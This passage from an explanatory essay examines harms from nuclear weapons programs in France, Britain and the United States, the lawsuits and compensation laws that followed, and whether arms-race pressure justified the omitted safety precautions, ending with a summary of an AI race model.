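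In 1966, President de Gaulle wanted a weapon so that France would not depend on American protection, and underground testing was slower and harder to arrange than atmospheric testing. France was not trying to be first, so this kind of harm does not require a contest for supremacy. It was enough that France wanted the weapon soon and could test it far from most voters.

The dispute in Polynesia is over the size of the radiation doses. The French atomic energy commission published its estimates in 2006. Sébastien Philippe, working with French journalists on documents the government had declassified in 2013, concluded in 2021 that some doses were two to ten times higher than the commission had estimated. His group estimated that one test, Centaure in July 1974, could have given more than 1 mSv to about 110,000 people, most of the territory's population. The commission disputes the reanalysis.

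The figure of 1 mSv matters because French law uses it as the threshold for compensation. It matters much less medically. If 110,000 people each received exactly 1 mSv, the National Research Council's risk figure would give:

110,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 11 extra cancers

Children on the islands closest to the tests received much more than that, mostly to the thyroid, but a French team estimated in 2023 that the tests had caused only about 2 percent of Polynesia's thyroid cancers. If the threshold is low and the exposed population large, France will mostly pay people whose cancers had other causes. The alternative is to refuse nearly everyone, as roughly happened after the first compensation law of 2010. In June 2025 a parliamentary inquiry recommended that France drop the threshold and apologize. The Algerians have received almost no compensation.

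### British veterans in 2026

About 22,000 British servicemen, many of them conscripts, took part in Britain's nuclear tests. Nearly 1,000 veterans sued the Ministry of Defence, but in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that nine of the ten lead claims were filed too late. Veterans could still seek war pensions, for which they need only raise a reasonable doubt about the cause of their illness. In 2016 a tribunal rejected all but one of a group of pension claims. According to the ministry's account in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), it did so even after assuming, for the sake of argument, that fallout had landed on Christmas Island, in the Pacific, after every explosion there.

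The tribunal did not know about a draft review of the island's radiation readings, written in 2014 by two scientists at the government's weapons laboratory. The draft described the official 1993 report on which the government based its position as "incomplete and, in some cases, factually inaccurate". Ministry officials asked to see the draft in January 2015, and the government's lawyers, the Treasury Solicitor's Department, commissioned a reviewer, who rejected the draft's conclusions. The draft became public only in March 2026, after a leak to the *Mirror*. In *Bulloch*, the Utah sheep case, the American government had likewise not told the court about doubts on its own side.

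The two historians Hill and Hogg (2026), in *What secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests*, point to readings of up to seven times the normal background and think this would satisfy the pension rules. They may be right about the law, but the readings do not imply a large dose. Even if natural radiation on the island had been as high as the American average, and the readings had stayed at their peak for a month, the dose would be:

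3 mSv × 7 ÷ 12 = 1.75 mSv

That leaves out anything the men took in from rainwater or local fish, which the newly released files suggest were contaminated. The draft describes the fallout as too slight to affect health.

Many veterans have focused instead on their missing blood tests. In July 2026 the ministry published the results of a long search for them and said it had found no evidence of intentional concealment. Army Historical Branch's *Blood and Urine Monitoring Arrangements for British Army Participants in Nuclear Tests* projects from 350 files that 2,362 soldiers should have had a blood count before leaving, and that 1,353 of them had no test or no surviving record. In about 484 of those cases, the papers probably went missing after officials took them out to consider a pension claim, so applying may have led to the loss of records that some men needed to support their claims. The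 missing tests are probably less useful than the veterans hope, since a blood count taken before a nuclear test only gives a baseline for comparison with later counts.

The campaign group LABRATS (2026) called the findings further proof of a cover-up. In September Tobias Ellwood, a former veterans minister, said the Ministry of Defence had "deliberately withheld" medical records, and that some of what he had told Parliament on its advice was "a complete lie" (Wilson, 2026, *Ministry of Defence withheld information about nuclear test veterans' records*). The ministry pointed to its published search.

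On November 25 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an independent panel under Bishop James Jones, who had led a similar one on the deaths of 97 football fans at Hillsborough (*PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans*, 2026). Its terms of reference are due by January. *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives October 2027, the 75th anniversary of the first British test, as the target for an interim report. The panel will not be a statutory inquiry, so it cannot compel witnesses, though a bill before Parliament would oblige officials to be candid with it. The announcement did not offer compensation to the veterans, who have had a medal since 2022.

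Burnham also told Parliament it was "a fact" that the men had suffered cancer at far above the expected rate and that illness had passed to their descendants, but the evidence is much weaker than that. Government-funded studies comparing the veterans with similar servicemen have found about the same overall rate of cancer, with some sign of extra leukemia. Anderson (2026), in *UK Nuclear Test Veterans*, found no significant link between genetic damage in veterans and illness reported in their families. The panel would not help the families by starting from the prime minister's conclusion.

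### How the secrets came out

| What the government hid | When it happened | When it became public | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Green Run at Hanford | 1949 | 1986 | Residents demanded old records |
| Mayak's tank explosion | 1957 | 1976, admitted 1989 | An exile's article, then the opening of the Soviet system |
| Fallout on Tahiti | 1974 | Admitted 2006 | Veterans' campaigns and an inquiry by Polynesia's assembly |
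| The British fallout review | 2014 | 2026 | A leak to a newspaper |

The United States kept the Green Run secret for 37 years, five years longer than the Soviet Union took to admit its explosion. Democracy made more difference to what people could do with partial knowledge than to how long the government kept a particular event secret. Utah ranchers sued the government within three years of their sheep dying, and scientists in St. Louis could collect baby teeth and publish the results while the tests continued. Residents of Muslyumovo could not have done either in the 1950s.

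Winning the race explains little of the harm, since the Soviet Union came second and treated the people near its plutonium plant worse than the United States did. Haste helps explain why Hanford's releases peaked in 1945 and Mayak's heaviest dumping came in 1950 and 1951, but France harmed people without racing for the lead. The kind of government seems to have affected the size of the doses near the plants, though two plants are too few to generalize from. American democracy did little for the miners or the people of Rongelap. Every country was secretive, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of secrecy.

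Outsiders know least about China, which carried out 45 nuclear tests at Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang, from 1964 to 1996, about half of them in the open air. The government has paid subsidies to some soldiers who took part. It has published no independently checkable study of radiation doses or cancer among the people living nearby, many of whom are Uyghurs. The Japanese physicist Jun Takada has estimated 190,000 deaths, but without local measurements that figure is little better than a guess. The state that ran the tests is still in power, and Chinese courts and newspapers have not been free to investigate.

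## Lawsuits and compensation laws

The British veterans lost in court mainly because they had sued too late. Americans injured by the weapons program usually had no right to sue their government at all. Nearly all who sued lost, including some whose judges believed the government had been careless and had made them ill. Congress later paid many of the injured under two laws, which use very different methods to decide who receives money.

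### When a citizen may sue

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress consented generally in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue over a federal employee's negligence much as they could sue a private company. But one of the Act's exceptions, the discretionary function exception, protects officials' policy choices "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so that judges in injury cases cannot overrule decisions that belong to Congress and the executive.

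The act does not define "discretionary". The Supreme Court read the word broadly in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), which arose after two ships carrying government fertilizer blew up at Texas City in 1947, killing more than 500 people. The Court held that the exception covered everything from the cabinet's decision to export the fertilizer to the temperature at which workers bagged it. Two years later, the Court let a towing company sue over a lighthouse that the Coast Guard had failed to maintain. Many lower courts concluded that the government was immune for planning but not for carelessness in carrying out a plan.

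Congress compensated the Texas City victims in 1955, eight years after the explosion. Their injuries had occurred within about a day, and the cause was clear.

### Soldiers and contractors

Soldiers faced a separate barrier. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), which arose from a barracks fire and two botched surgeries by army doctors, the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the government over injuries "incident to the service". Paul Figley (2019), who had been one of the government's lawyers in the Navajo miners' case, defended the ruling before Congress as a good-faith reading of what lawmakers had intended. The usual justifications are that soldiers already have veterans' benefits and that lawsuits would weaken military discipline.

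Courts applied the rule to veterans' children too, although the argument from discipline is weak when a man develops leukemia twenty years after leaving the army, and weaker when the plaintiff is his child. *Atomic Veterans' Children* (1983) describes how a federal appeals court "reluctantly" reversed a ruling that would have let one such family sue.

Other test participants sued the private companies and universities that had helped run the tests. In October 1984 Congress made the government the defendant in all such cases, including those already in court, and the government then claimed its own immunity. The Ninth Circuit upheld the change and dismissed the suits in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (1987). Congress had a fair reason for the law, since the government would have had to reimburse the contractors anyway, but it could have covered the contractors'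 liability without also letting the government's immunity block the claims.

### *Allen v. United States*

The largest fallout case began in Utah in August 1979. It had 1,192 plaintiffs, and the lawyers chose 24 cases of cancer or leukemia to try first. Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah heard 98 witnesses in the fall of 1982 and then spent seventeen months on his opinion. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), he ruled for the plaintiffs in ten of the 24 cases.

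Jenkins held that discretion means making a deliberate choice. The AEC's stated policy was to protect people near the Nevada site, and in September 1953 one of its committees had recommended teaching residents about the hazard and promptly reporting their exposures. The AEC had never decided, as a policy, to leave them unwarned. In his view the test site staff had failed to do enough to carry out the policy of protecting residents, which was ordinary negligence.

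Jenkins contrasted this with an imaginary official who decides that the tests cannot wait, that some people will get hurt, and that nobody may tell them. He wrote that no court could do anything about such a decision because it would be a policy choice. On his reading, the government could be liable for carelessness but not for deliberately sacrificing people.

The plaintiffs also had to prove that fallout had caused their illnesses. Ball (1985), in *The Problems and Prospects of Fashioning a Remedy for Radiation Injury Plaintiffs*, explains that such plaintiffs may have only statistics showing more cases than usual in their area. Joseph Lyon, whose study had found 2.44 times the usual leukemia mortality among children in southern Utah, testified that the chance that fallout had caused a given leukemia was between 59 and 71 percent. Figures like these follow from a simple formula. The excess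 relative risk (ERR) is the added risk divided by the risk without exposure, so a rate 2.44 times normal means an ERR of 1.44:

probability of causation = ERR ÷ (1 + ERR) = 1.44 ÷ 2.44 = 59 percent

If the government had negligently exposed a group of people, and one of them developed an illness that radiation can cause, Jenkins looked at factors such as age, dose, place and the delay before the illness. If these factors connected the illness to fallout strongly enough, the government had to produce persuasive evidence against the connection. He did not require a particular percentage. He justified this approach partly by a California case in which a father and son had drowned in a motel pool without a lifeguard. The motel's negligence had also removed the best witness to how they died, just as the AEC's failure to measure people's doses had left the Utah plaintiffs without records.

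The ten successful cases involved eight leukemias, a breast cancer and a thyroid cancer. Jenkins awarded $2.66 million in nine of them and left the amount in the tenth open. Four of the leukemia victims had been children during the tests or were not yet born when they began, and later research supports the rulings in their cases fairly well. The thyroid case was also strong, because the government itself estimated the woman's dose at about 30 to 340 rad. The evidence was weaker for the other four leukemia victims, all men, since the larger Utah study of 1990 found no clear link between fallout and leukemia across all ages.

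The government also argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late because they should have known by 1977 that fallout had made them ill. Jenkins pointed out that the government's lawyers were arguing at the same time that scientists still could not establish the connection.

### The reversal

About six weeks after Jenkins ruled, the Supreme Court decided *Varig Airlines*, a case about aircraft that had caught fire after federal safety checks. The Court held that immunity depends on the kind of decision, not on the rank of the official who makes it. This removed much of the basis for distinguishing planning decisions from operational ones.

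The Tenth Circuit then reversed the awards in *Allen v. United States* (1987). Congress had told the AEC to protect health but left it to decide how, so the safety plans were policy decisions. The plaintiffs had not shown that test staff disobeyed a specific instruction in those plans. Their whole case was that the government "could have made better plans", which the judges thought was probably true but not enough to make the government liable. The judges did not consider whether fallout had caused the illnesses. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to LSU Law's *Atomic Fallout Cases*.

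Judge Monroe McKay agreed with the result but disliked it. He wrote that "the king can do no wrong" still applied two hundred years after Americans had thrown out George III. He thought the evidence fully supported Jenkins's findings of negligence, including the finding that officials had decided not to test milk for fear of alarming the public. But under *Varig*, he wrote, the exception protected decisions about how to inform people without alarming them.

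The appeals court had little room to rule otherwise after *Varig*. There is a good argument that judges should not decide whether a country needs nuclear tests, but compensating these plaintiffs for past injuries would not have stopped any tests. The ruling also discourages agencies from writing detailed safety rules. McKay noted that the government could have lost its immunity if staff had broken a specific safety rule, so an agency can avoid that legal risk by keeping its rules vague.

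### *Begay v. United States*

Judge William Copple of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona decided the Navajo miners' case, *Begay v. United States*, in July 1984, two months after Jenkins's ruling. The case had about 200 plaintiffs, and Copple tried the claims of eleven miners or their survivors. His opinion gives another reason for the Public Health Service's silence, besides the need to get into the mines. Officials had decided not to tell the men about the radiation "for fear that many miners would quit", which would have interrupted production of uranium that the government badly needed.

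That finding helped to defeat the miners. Copple quoted Jenkins's imaginary official and held that high-level leaders had really chosen, as a matter of policy, to leave most mine safety to the states, to study the men, and not to warn them. He distinguished *Allen* by saying that the Nevada staff had disobeyed detailed instructions to warn people, although the appeals court in *Allen* later found no example of this. He also held that inspectors on the reservation had discretion because there was no enforceable radiation limit before 1967, so the government's delay in setting one strengthened its defense.

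The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Begay v. United States* (1985). It relied on a regulation that let the Surgeon General release research findings when he judged this to be in the public interest, and held that this discretion also let him withhold them. Copple had written that the miners' tragedy "cries for redress", but that Congress would have to provide it. Utah miners lost a similar suit in the Tenth Circuit, *Barnson v. U.S.*

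Balancing uranium supplies against miners' lives was a policy choice. It is harder to see why the legal protection for such choices should have covered doctors who regularly examined the miners without warning them of the danger. The judges relied on evidence that the doctors' silence met the professional standards of the time, but those were standards for running a study.

### Proof again, and the end of the Hanford cases

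In a 1988 case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court narrowed the exception somewhat by stressing that it covers only judgments based on policy. Workers from the Nevada test site then overcame the government's claim of immunity, but they lost at trial in 1994 because they could not prove that radiation had caused their cancers.

Hanford's neighbors could avoid the government's immunity by suing the contractors, because the 1984 law covered only weapons testing. Several thousand people sued DuPont, General Electric and other companies from 1990 on. In 1998 the trial judge dismissed most of the claims because those plaintiffs could not show that Hanford had at least doubled their risk. By the formula above, doubling the risk means an ERR of 1 and a probability of 50 percent. An appeals court revived the claims in 2002, ruling that the judge had used the wrong test for that stage of the case.

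The first six cases reached a jury in 2005. Two people with thyroid cancer won a little over $500,000 between them, and the other four plaintiffs lost at that trial or a retrial. The appeals court later held the companies strictly liable, so plaintiffs did not have to prove carelessness, but they still had to prove that the companies had caused their illnesses. The last claims ended in confidential settlements in October 2015, 25 years after the litigation began. Taxpayers covered the companies' legal costs of tens of millions of dollars, under the same kind of indemnity that paid for the Rocky Flats settlement.

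### RECA: cause by presumption

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in October 1990 and used it to apologize to the people harmed. A claimant needs only a listed disease and proof of having lived or worked in a listed place for the required time. Nobody estimates the claimant's radiation dose, and the claimant does not have to show negligence. Anyone who accepts the money gives up the right to sue the government over the same injury.

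| Group | Payment in 1990 | Payment since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Downwinders (people who lived where fallout came down) | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Participants in the tests | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | $100,000, miners only | $100,000 |
| People near Manhattan Project waste | None | Usually $50,000, or $25,000 to survivors |

The nine awards in *Allen* had averaged nearly $300,000, six times what a downwinder could get in 1990. The miners' payment has never risen, and inflation has cut its value by more than half.

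At first, miners had to prove their exposure. A nonsmoker needed 200 working level months (WLM), the unit of exposure to radon's decay products, and smokers needed more. Amendments in 2000 cut the requirement to 40 WLM and made mill workers and ore haulers eligible. At 10 working levels, which was common in the 1950s, a miner would have reached 40 WLM in about four months. The amendments brought in so many claims that the money ran out, and for a time the Justice Department sent sick miners letters promising to pay them later. A 2002 law let miners qualify with a year's work instead of a measured exposure.

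### EEOICPA: cause by estimate

EEOICPA, the law that compensates sick weapons workers, also dates from 2000. It provides $150,000 and medical care for qualifying cancers, and a later addition pays many contractor employees up to $250,000 more for disability and lost wages. Uranium workers who received RECA payments can get another $50,000 and medical care.

For many workers with cancer, government scientists estimate the radiation dose from badges, urine tests and workplace records. They calculate a probability of causation with the formula that Lyon's testimony reflected. Because both the dose and the risk are uncertain, a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with different plausible values and ranks the results. The claim succeeds if the 99th percentile, the value that only one result in a hundred exceeds, is at least 50 percent.

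Suppose a worker's central estimate is an ERR of 0.3, and the 99th percentile is 1.2:

central estimate: 0.3 ÷ 1.3 = 23 percent

99th percentile: 1.2 ÷ 2.2 = 55 percent

The government pays this worker, although radiation probably did not cause the cancer.

Congress also let groups of workers skip the calculation when the records are too poor to estimate their doses. Members qualify if they have one of 22 listed cancers and, in most cases, worked at least 250 days on the job. More than a hundred groups are now covered, including workers from Mallinckrodt's St. Louis plant and Rocky Flats. Of the workers whose doses the government has estimated, fewer than a third reach 50 percent.

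Veterans can use either approach. Under a 1984 law, the Department of Veterans Affairs considers a veteran's estimated dose. The estimates were meant to favor veterans, but in 2003 a National Research Council committee found that the Pentagon's upper limits on their doses were often too low. Under a 1988 law, the department presumes that radiation caused certain cancers, originally 13 and now 21, in veterans who took part in atmospheric tests or the occupation of Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The benefits are monthly payments and medical care, which can be worth far more than RECA's single payment.

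### Whom each law wrongly pays or leaves out

The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) pays mostly people whose cancers had other causes. In New Mexico, the Trinity test is projected to cause 290 to 1,000 extra cancers, compared with about 183,000 solid cancers that would have occurred anyway. A typical case therefore has roughly a 1 in 600 to 1 in 200 chance of being due to the test. The chance is higher for thyroid cancer and for people who were children in the worst-hit counties, but the payment is the same for everyone who qualifies.

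RECA's list of covered diseases is also generous. In *Timothy v. United States* (1985), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, the government relied on a retired Harvard professor who swore to "no causal relationship whatsoever" between radiation and two fallout plaintiffs' lymphomas. One of the plaintiffs who lost in *Allen* also had a lymphoma. RECA now pays $100,000 for most lymphomas, although the evidence that radiation causes them is still weaker than it is for leukemia.

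The law excludes other people who have a stronger case, because eligibility depends on geographic boundaries. The National Cancer Institute found some of the highest thyroid doses in parts of Idaho and Montana. Congress added Idaho only in 2025, and Montana is still excluded. Yet anyone who lived in Utah for the required time can qualify, even in places that received less fallout.

The estimates under EEOICPA follow the radiation more closely, but they also produce errors. If a hundred workers each have the 23 percent chance in the example, radiation caused about 23 of their cancers and the government pays all hundred. Suppose another hundred have the same central estimate but better records, so that their 99th percentile is an ERR of only 0.8, or 44 percent. The government pays none of them, although radiation caused just as many of their cancers. Good record-keeping can therefore hurt a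 worker's claim. This is hard to explain to a worker whose badge was accurate, but it makes some sense for the same reason as the missing lifeguard, because the government and its contractors kept the records and should bear the cost of the gaps.

The formula may also miss some victims because, as the epidemiologist Sander Greenland pointed out in 1999, it counts only extra cases. If radiation causes a cancer ten years earlier than the person would otherwise have developed it, the radiation has done serious harm without adding a case.

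In 2005 another National Research Council committee recommended replacing RECA's map with estimates, for people anywhere in the country, of the probability that fallout caused their cancer, and warned that few would qualify. This would treat places more fairly, but it would refuse nearly everyone fallout injured. No method can identify which cancers fallout caused, so Congress must either pay many people whose cancers had other causes or leave most of the victims with nothing. Because the AEC chose not to measure residents' doses, paying too many people seems the better mistake, though Congress could still redraw the map to follow the fallout.

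### The lapse and the expansion

The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act was due to expire in 2022, and Congress extended it for two years. In March 2024 the Senate voted 69 to 30 for a large expansion, but House leaders objected to its estimated cost of $50 billion or more and never held a vote. The law lapsed that June, and the Justice Department stopped taking new claims. By then the department had approved about 41,000 claims worth about $2.6 billion.

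Congress revived the law on July 4, 2025, in a large tax and spending act. The Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014, updated 2026) lists the new rules. Downwinder coverage now includes all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico and parts of Arizona and Nevada. It usually requires one year's residence, down from two for most claimants. The employment cutoff for uranium workers has moved from 1971 to 1990. The law also covers people who spent at least two years near certain waste sites in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska.

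New Mexico's downwinders waited longest to become eligible for compensation. The 1990 law covered people who had taken part in the Trinity test but not the families living around it. Those families first became eligible on July 4, 2025, almost 80 years after the explosion on July 16, 1945. Utah's downwinders had waited nearly 40 years from the first Nevada test. By 2025, most of the adults who saw the Trinity flash were dead. The survivors of an eligible victim can share a single payment.

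On November 17, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced it had awarded more than $1 billion since the expansion. It had received over 67,000 claims and approved over 14,000, or about one in five. The average award was roughly $70,000, which suggests many awards went to people near the waste sites, since the other groups get $100,000.

RECA has awarded about $3.6 billion, and EEOICPA, the program for workers, has paid more than $25 billion. EEOICPA accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the combined total of at least $28 billion, partly because it pays for years of medical care.

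### The deadline and the places still left out

Claimants must file by December 31, 2027, and the fund that pays them closes a year later. People who have to find proof of where they lived in the 1950s have little time to do so. The deadline also excludes anyone whose cancer appears later, although a person exposed as a child in 1962 could still develop cancer in the 2030s.

On August 17, 2026, James Moylan, Guam's delegate to the House, introduced H.R. 10115, which would move the deadline to 2042. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) lists the places the bill would add, including Guam, Montana, Colorado, and the rest of Arizona and Nevada. The bill would also cover areas around Hanford, Rocky Flats and the Colorado mill that processed part of the St. Louis waste. Veterans who cleaned up radioactive debris at Enewetak, in the Marshall Islands, could also file claims.

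The summary from Moylan's House office, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), says every group would receive $150,000, the same as the basic payment to weapons workers. Claimants could use sworn statements where records are missing, which would especially help elderly people and their survivors.

Guam and Montana have reasonable claims based on fallout. The case for the Hanford and Rocky Flats areas depends more on how the government treated people there than on proven illness. The large thyroid study at Hanford found no link between radiation dose and thyroid disease, and the dose reconstruction at Rocky Flats found low risks. But Congress has already accepted similar evidence in St. Louis, so it would be hard to explain why residents there qualify when people near Hanford do not.

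The bill had two Republican and nine Democratic backers, and as of late August, AIP's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on it beyond its introduction. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and people will have less than a year left to file under the present law.

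## Whether the race required these harms

Judge Copple ruled against the Navajo miners partly because the country had urgently needed uranium, and officials defended fallout and secrecy in similar terms. That defense works only if a safer course would have slowed the work enough, or given away enough information, to matter. This is hard to believe in several of the worst American cases.

### The American cases compared

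The years in this table run from the start of exposure. "Payment" means the first law, verdict or settlement that offered the group money.

| People exposed | What officials knew, and when | Precaution available | Main reasons for silence | Years to disclosure | Years to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford's neighbors, from 1944 | Iodine was reaching livestock, by 1946 | Longer cooling of fuel, stored feed | Weapons secrecy, public reaction | 42 | 61 to 71, through lawsuits |
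| Families near Trinity, 1945 | Fallout could reach towns, before the test | Evacuation, clean water | Wartime secrecy, fear of lawsuits | Gradual | 80 |
| Plutonium patients, from 1945 | Cancer was possible in 10 or 20 years, from the start | Asking for consent | Wartime secrecy, then fear of lawsuits | 48 | About 51 |
| Neighbors of the St. Louis waste, from 1946 | Drums were failing, by 1949 | Repacking or burial | Officials called the risk minor | 44 | 79 |
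| Uranium miners, from 1948 | Radon would probably injure them, by 1951 | Fans, warnings | Access to the mines, fear that men would quit | 11 | 42 |
| Children drinking milk after Nevada tests, from 1951 | Iodine passed into milk, by 1953 to 1955 | Stored or powdered milk | Fear of opposition to testing | 12 in St. George, 46 nationally | 39, near the site only |
| Soldiers at the Nevada tests, from 1951 | Radiation was a hazard, from the start | Greater distance | Military secrecy | 45, when Congress lifted the oath | 33 |
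| Rocky Flats' neighbors, from 1957 | Plutonium had gone up the stack, in 1957 | Fireproof filters, sound drums | Weapons secrecy | 13 | 59 |

The people harmed waited at least 33 years for compensation. Only some of the reasons for silence related to a foreign enemy. An agency with no foreign rival would still have worried about lawsuits, bad publicity and losing the goodwill of mine owners.

### When a race makes the difference

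A simple condition helps to separate the pressure of a race from plain indifference to the victims. It is a homemade illustration with invented numbers, and it comes from no published model. Suppose that an official takes a precaution only if:

wH > qV + c

H is the harm that the precaution would prevent, and w is the weight the official gives it, from 0 (ignoring the victims) to 1 (caring as much as they do). V is the value of winning the race, q is how much the precaution lowers the chance of winning, and c is its direct cost. Let H be 100, V be 1,000, q be 0.01 and c be 5:

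with a race: w × 100 > 0.01 × 1,000 + 5, so w must exceed 0.15

with no race (q = 0): w × 100 > 5, so w must exceed 0.05

An official who gives the victims a weight w of 0.1 would take the precaution in ordinary times but not in a race, so in this case the race causes the harm. An official whose w is 0.02 would not take it in either situation, so removing the rival would save nobody. An official who gives the victims full weight would take it in both situations, and would drop it only if it lowered the chance of winning by more than 9.5 percentage points.

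Nobody can measure w or q for a real decision, but it is often possible to estimate q roughly from what the precaution would have delayed or revealed. If it would have delayed and revealed almost nothing, the race is a weak justification for omitting it.

### Precautions that would have cost time

Safety and speed did conflict at Hanford in early 1945, because cooling the fuel longer would have delayed the first plutonium during the war. The wartime reason for speed ended in August 1945, but the releases continued.

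Later events suggest that safety measures did little to slow the work after the war. In 1948 the chair of an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) working group on stack gases wrote that "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present", according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). By 1949 Hanford had cut its daily iodine releases a thousandfold. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that year, so the AEC was protecting Hanford's neighbors better just as the race became closer.

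Some of the secrecy at Hanford also had a military purpose. The Defense Department objected to a 1948 pamphlet on radioactive waste because a description of Hanford's pollution controls might help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. The worry that radioactivity readings from the Columbia River would reveal plutonium output was reasonable too, but Hanford could have advised people to eat less fish from the river without giving any numbers.

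Speed was also a reason for choosing Nevada. *Let Them Drink Milk* (Ortmeyer and Makhijani, 1997) reports that in 1948 an Air Force meteorologist, Colonel B. G. Holzman, recommended a test site on the East Coast because the prevailing winds blow from the west. The AEC chose a western site near its laboratories, expecting the location to help in "accelerating the pace of the weapons development program". With the Soviet Union in possession of the atomic bomb and a war under way in Korea, a reasonable official could have thought that faster development justified some fallout.

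A 1954 AEC report suggested holding each Nevada test series in late fall, when fewer storms would wash fallout out of the sky. The agency largely ignored the suggestion, although following it would have delayed a given test by some months at most.

Testing underground would have protected far more people. Harry Reid, a senator from Nevada, argued that the AEC could have done this "from the outset" in a statement printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60* (1998). He said officials accepted the extra time and expense only once the risks became evident. Reid was also using the history to oppose a nuclear waste site in his state. He may have underrated the difficulty, because a buried explosion could not show the army what a bomb did to buildings and equipment. The United States held its first fully contained underground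 test in 1957, so by then officials knew that at least some tests could be moved underground. It is unclear how much moving them all would have slowed the designers, and this is probably the hardest American case to judge.

### Precautions that would have cost almost nothing

The uranium mines are much easier to judge. Cutting radon decay products from 10 working levels to 2 in the large mines would have cost about 2 percent of the value of their uranium. Copple reasoned that the government needed an uninterrupted supply, but ACHRE could not see how ventilation would have interrupted it, since fresh air would have made the work more attractive. The committee also found no evidence that officials had relied on national security when they decided not to ventilate. Duncan Holaday, who had directed the government's survey of the mines, said in a 1986 deposition that he had never been instructed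 to hold back for national security reasons.

At least one AEC official made the same argument at the time. In May 1949 A. E. Gorman, a sanitary engineer, wrote that the agency had a "moral responsibility" to improve the mines because it bought most of the uranium. Gorman proposed adding a clause to its contracts and doubted that this would seriously affect production.

The shortage of uranium did not last, either. Employment underground peaked in 1960, and the government then cut its purchases. By 1966 American mines were producing about half as much ore as in 1961, and according to the Federal Radiation Council, the government was stretching out its remaining contracts to keep the industry going until power companies needed the fuel. So the government was trying to slow its purchases in the 1960s, when many small mines still had poor air. The council also reported estimates that an ordinary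 surgeon's mask would cut the radon decay products a miner breathed in by a factor of two to five. Miners disliked wearing masks during heavy work, so masks could not replace fans, but they would have helped until fans were installed.

Copple also found that officials feared the men would quit if they knew the risk. This finding supports a larger role for the race, because warning the men about an unventilated mine might well have reduced production. But ventilating the mine first would have removed most of their reason to quit.

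Advice about milk would not have delayed any test. The scientific evidence came quickly. Hanford researchers found radioactive iodine in the milk of dosed sheep in 1953, and a British dairy journal warned in 1954 about cows grazing near a reactor accident. In 1955 Herbert Parker of Hanford and two colleagues told a United Nations conference that the permitted level of iodine-131 in air was about ten thousand times too high to protect grazing animals. The AEC could perhaps claim ignorance for the Harry test of May 1953, but not for the tests of 1955 and 1957.

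A government could keep contaminated milk from its citizens, as Britain did in October 1957. After a fire at its Windscale plutonium plant released between 16,200 and 27,000 curies of radioactive iodine, officials had farmers pour away the milk from an area of about 200 square miles. The American government never ordered anyone to dump milk, though Ortmeyer and Makhijani estimate that the atmospheric tests of the 1950s released about 150 million curies of iodine-131.

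The American photographic film industry got the kind of warning that would have protected children. In the Las Vegas Sun article *Study's slow release may mean more thyroid cases*, a trade association official said the government used to telephone the industry after any radiation release, including those from foreign tests. Manufacturers could then hold suspect materials for a few months while the radioactive iodine decayed. Dairies could have done the same by turning fresh milk into powder or cheese and storing it.

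In 1962 Utah and Minnesota diverted contaminated milk, as Ortmeyer and Makhijani note. That September the Federal Radiation Council, whose members included the heads of the AEC and the Defense Department, decided that its exposure guides should not apply to fallout without more study. It reasoned that doses many times higher "would not result in a detectable increase in the incidence of disease". That was a reasonable prediction for most of the country, but many people could still fall ill without a detectable increase. The council also suggested that countermeasures might do more harm than good. Its director later told Congress that diverting milk would have caused malnutrition, but powdered milk would have prevented that.

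The best defense of the AEC's silence is that a warning might have led parents to demand an end to the tests, which would have affected the race. The AEC may have been right about this, since public alarm did help end open-air testing. But voters were entitled to decide how much danger to accept for the sake of the bomb, and the AEC took that decision away from them by hiding the danger.

Secrecy meant to prevent lawsuits had even less to do with the race. A 1947 AEC order classified papers on human experiments if they might lead to lawsuits, and ACHRE found that officials were still worried about public relations when they withheld details of the plutonium injections in the early 1970s. In the 1950s, AEC researchers used a cover story to collect stillborn infants' bones, which they tested for fallout. The committee found clear evidence that public relations was a reason for this secrecy,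 but it had trouble finding a security reason in documents of the time, and surviving participants could not reconstruct one.

### What the race models leave out

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of technology races, mostly with AI in mind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e stands for enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

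Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that gives up a sliver of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because a success happens only with probability s. On the other side, the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when gain and loss balance:

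se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

In this model, two teams with μ = 1 and enmity e = 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent once the teams learn their own skill or each other's.

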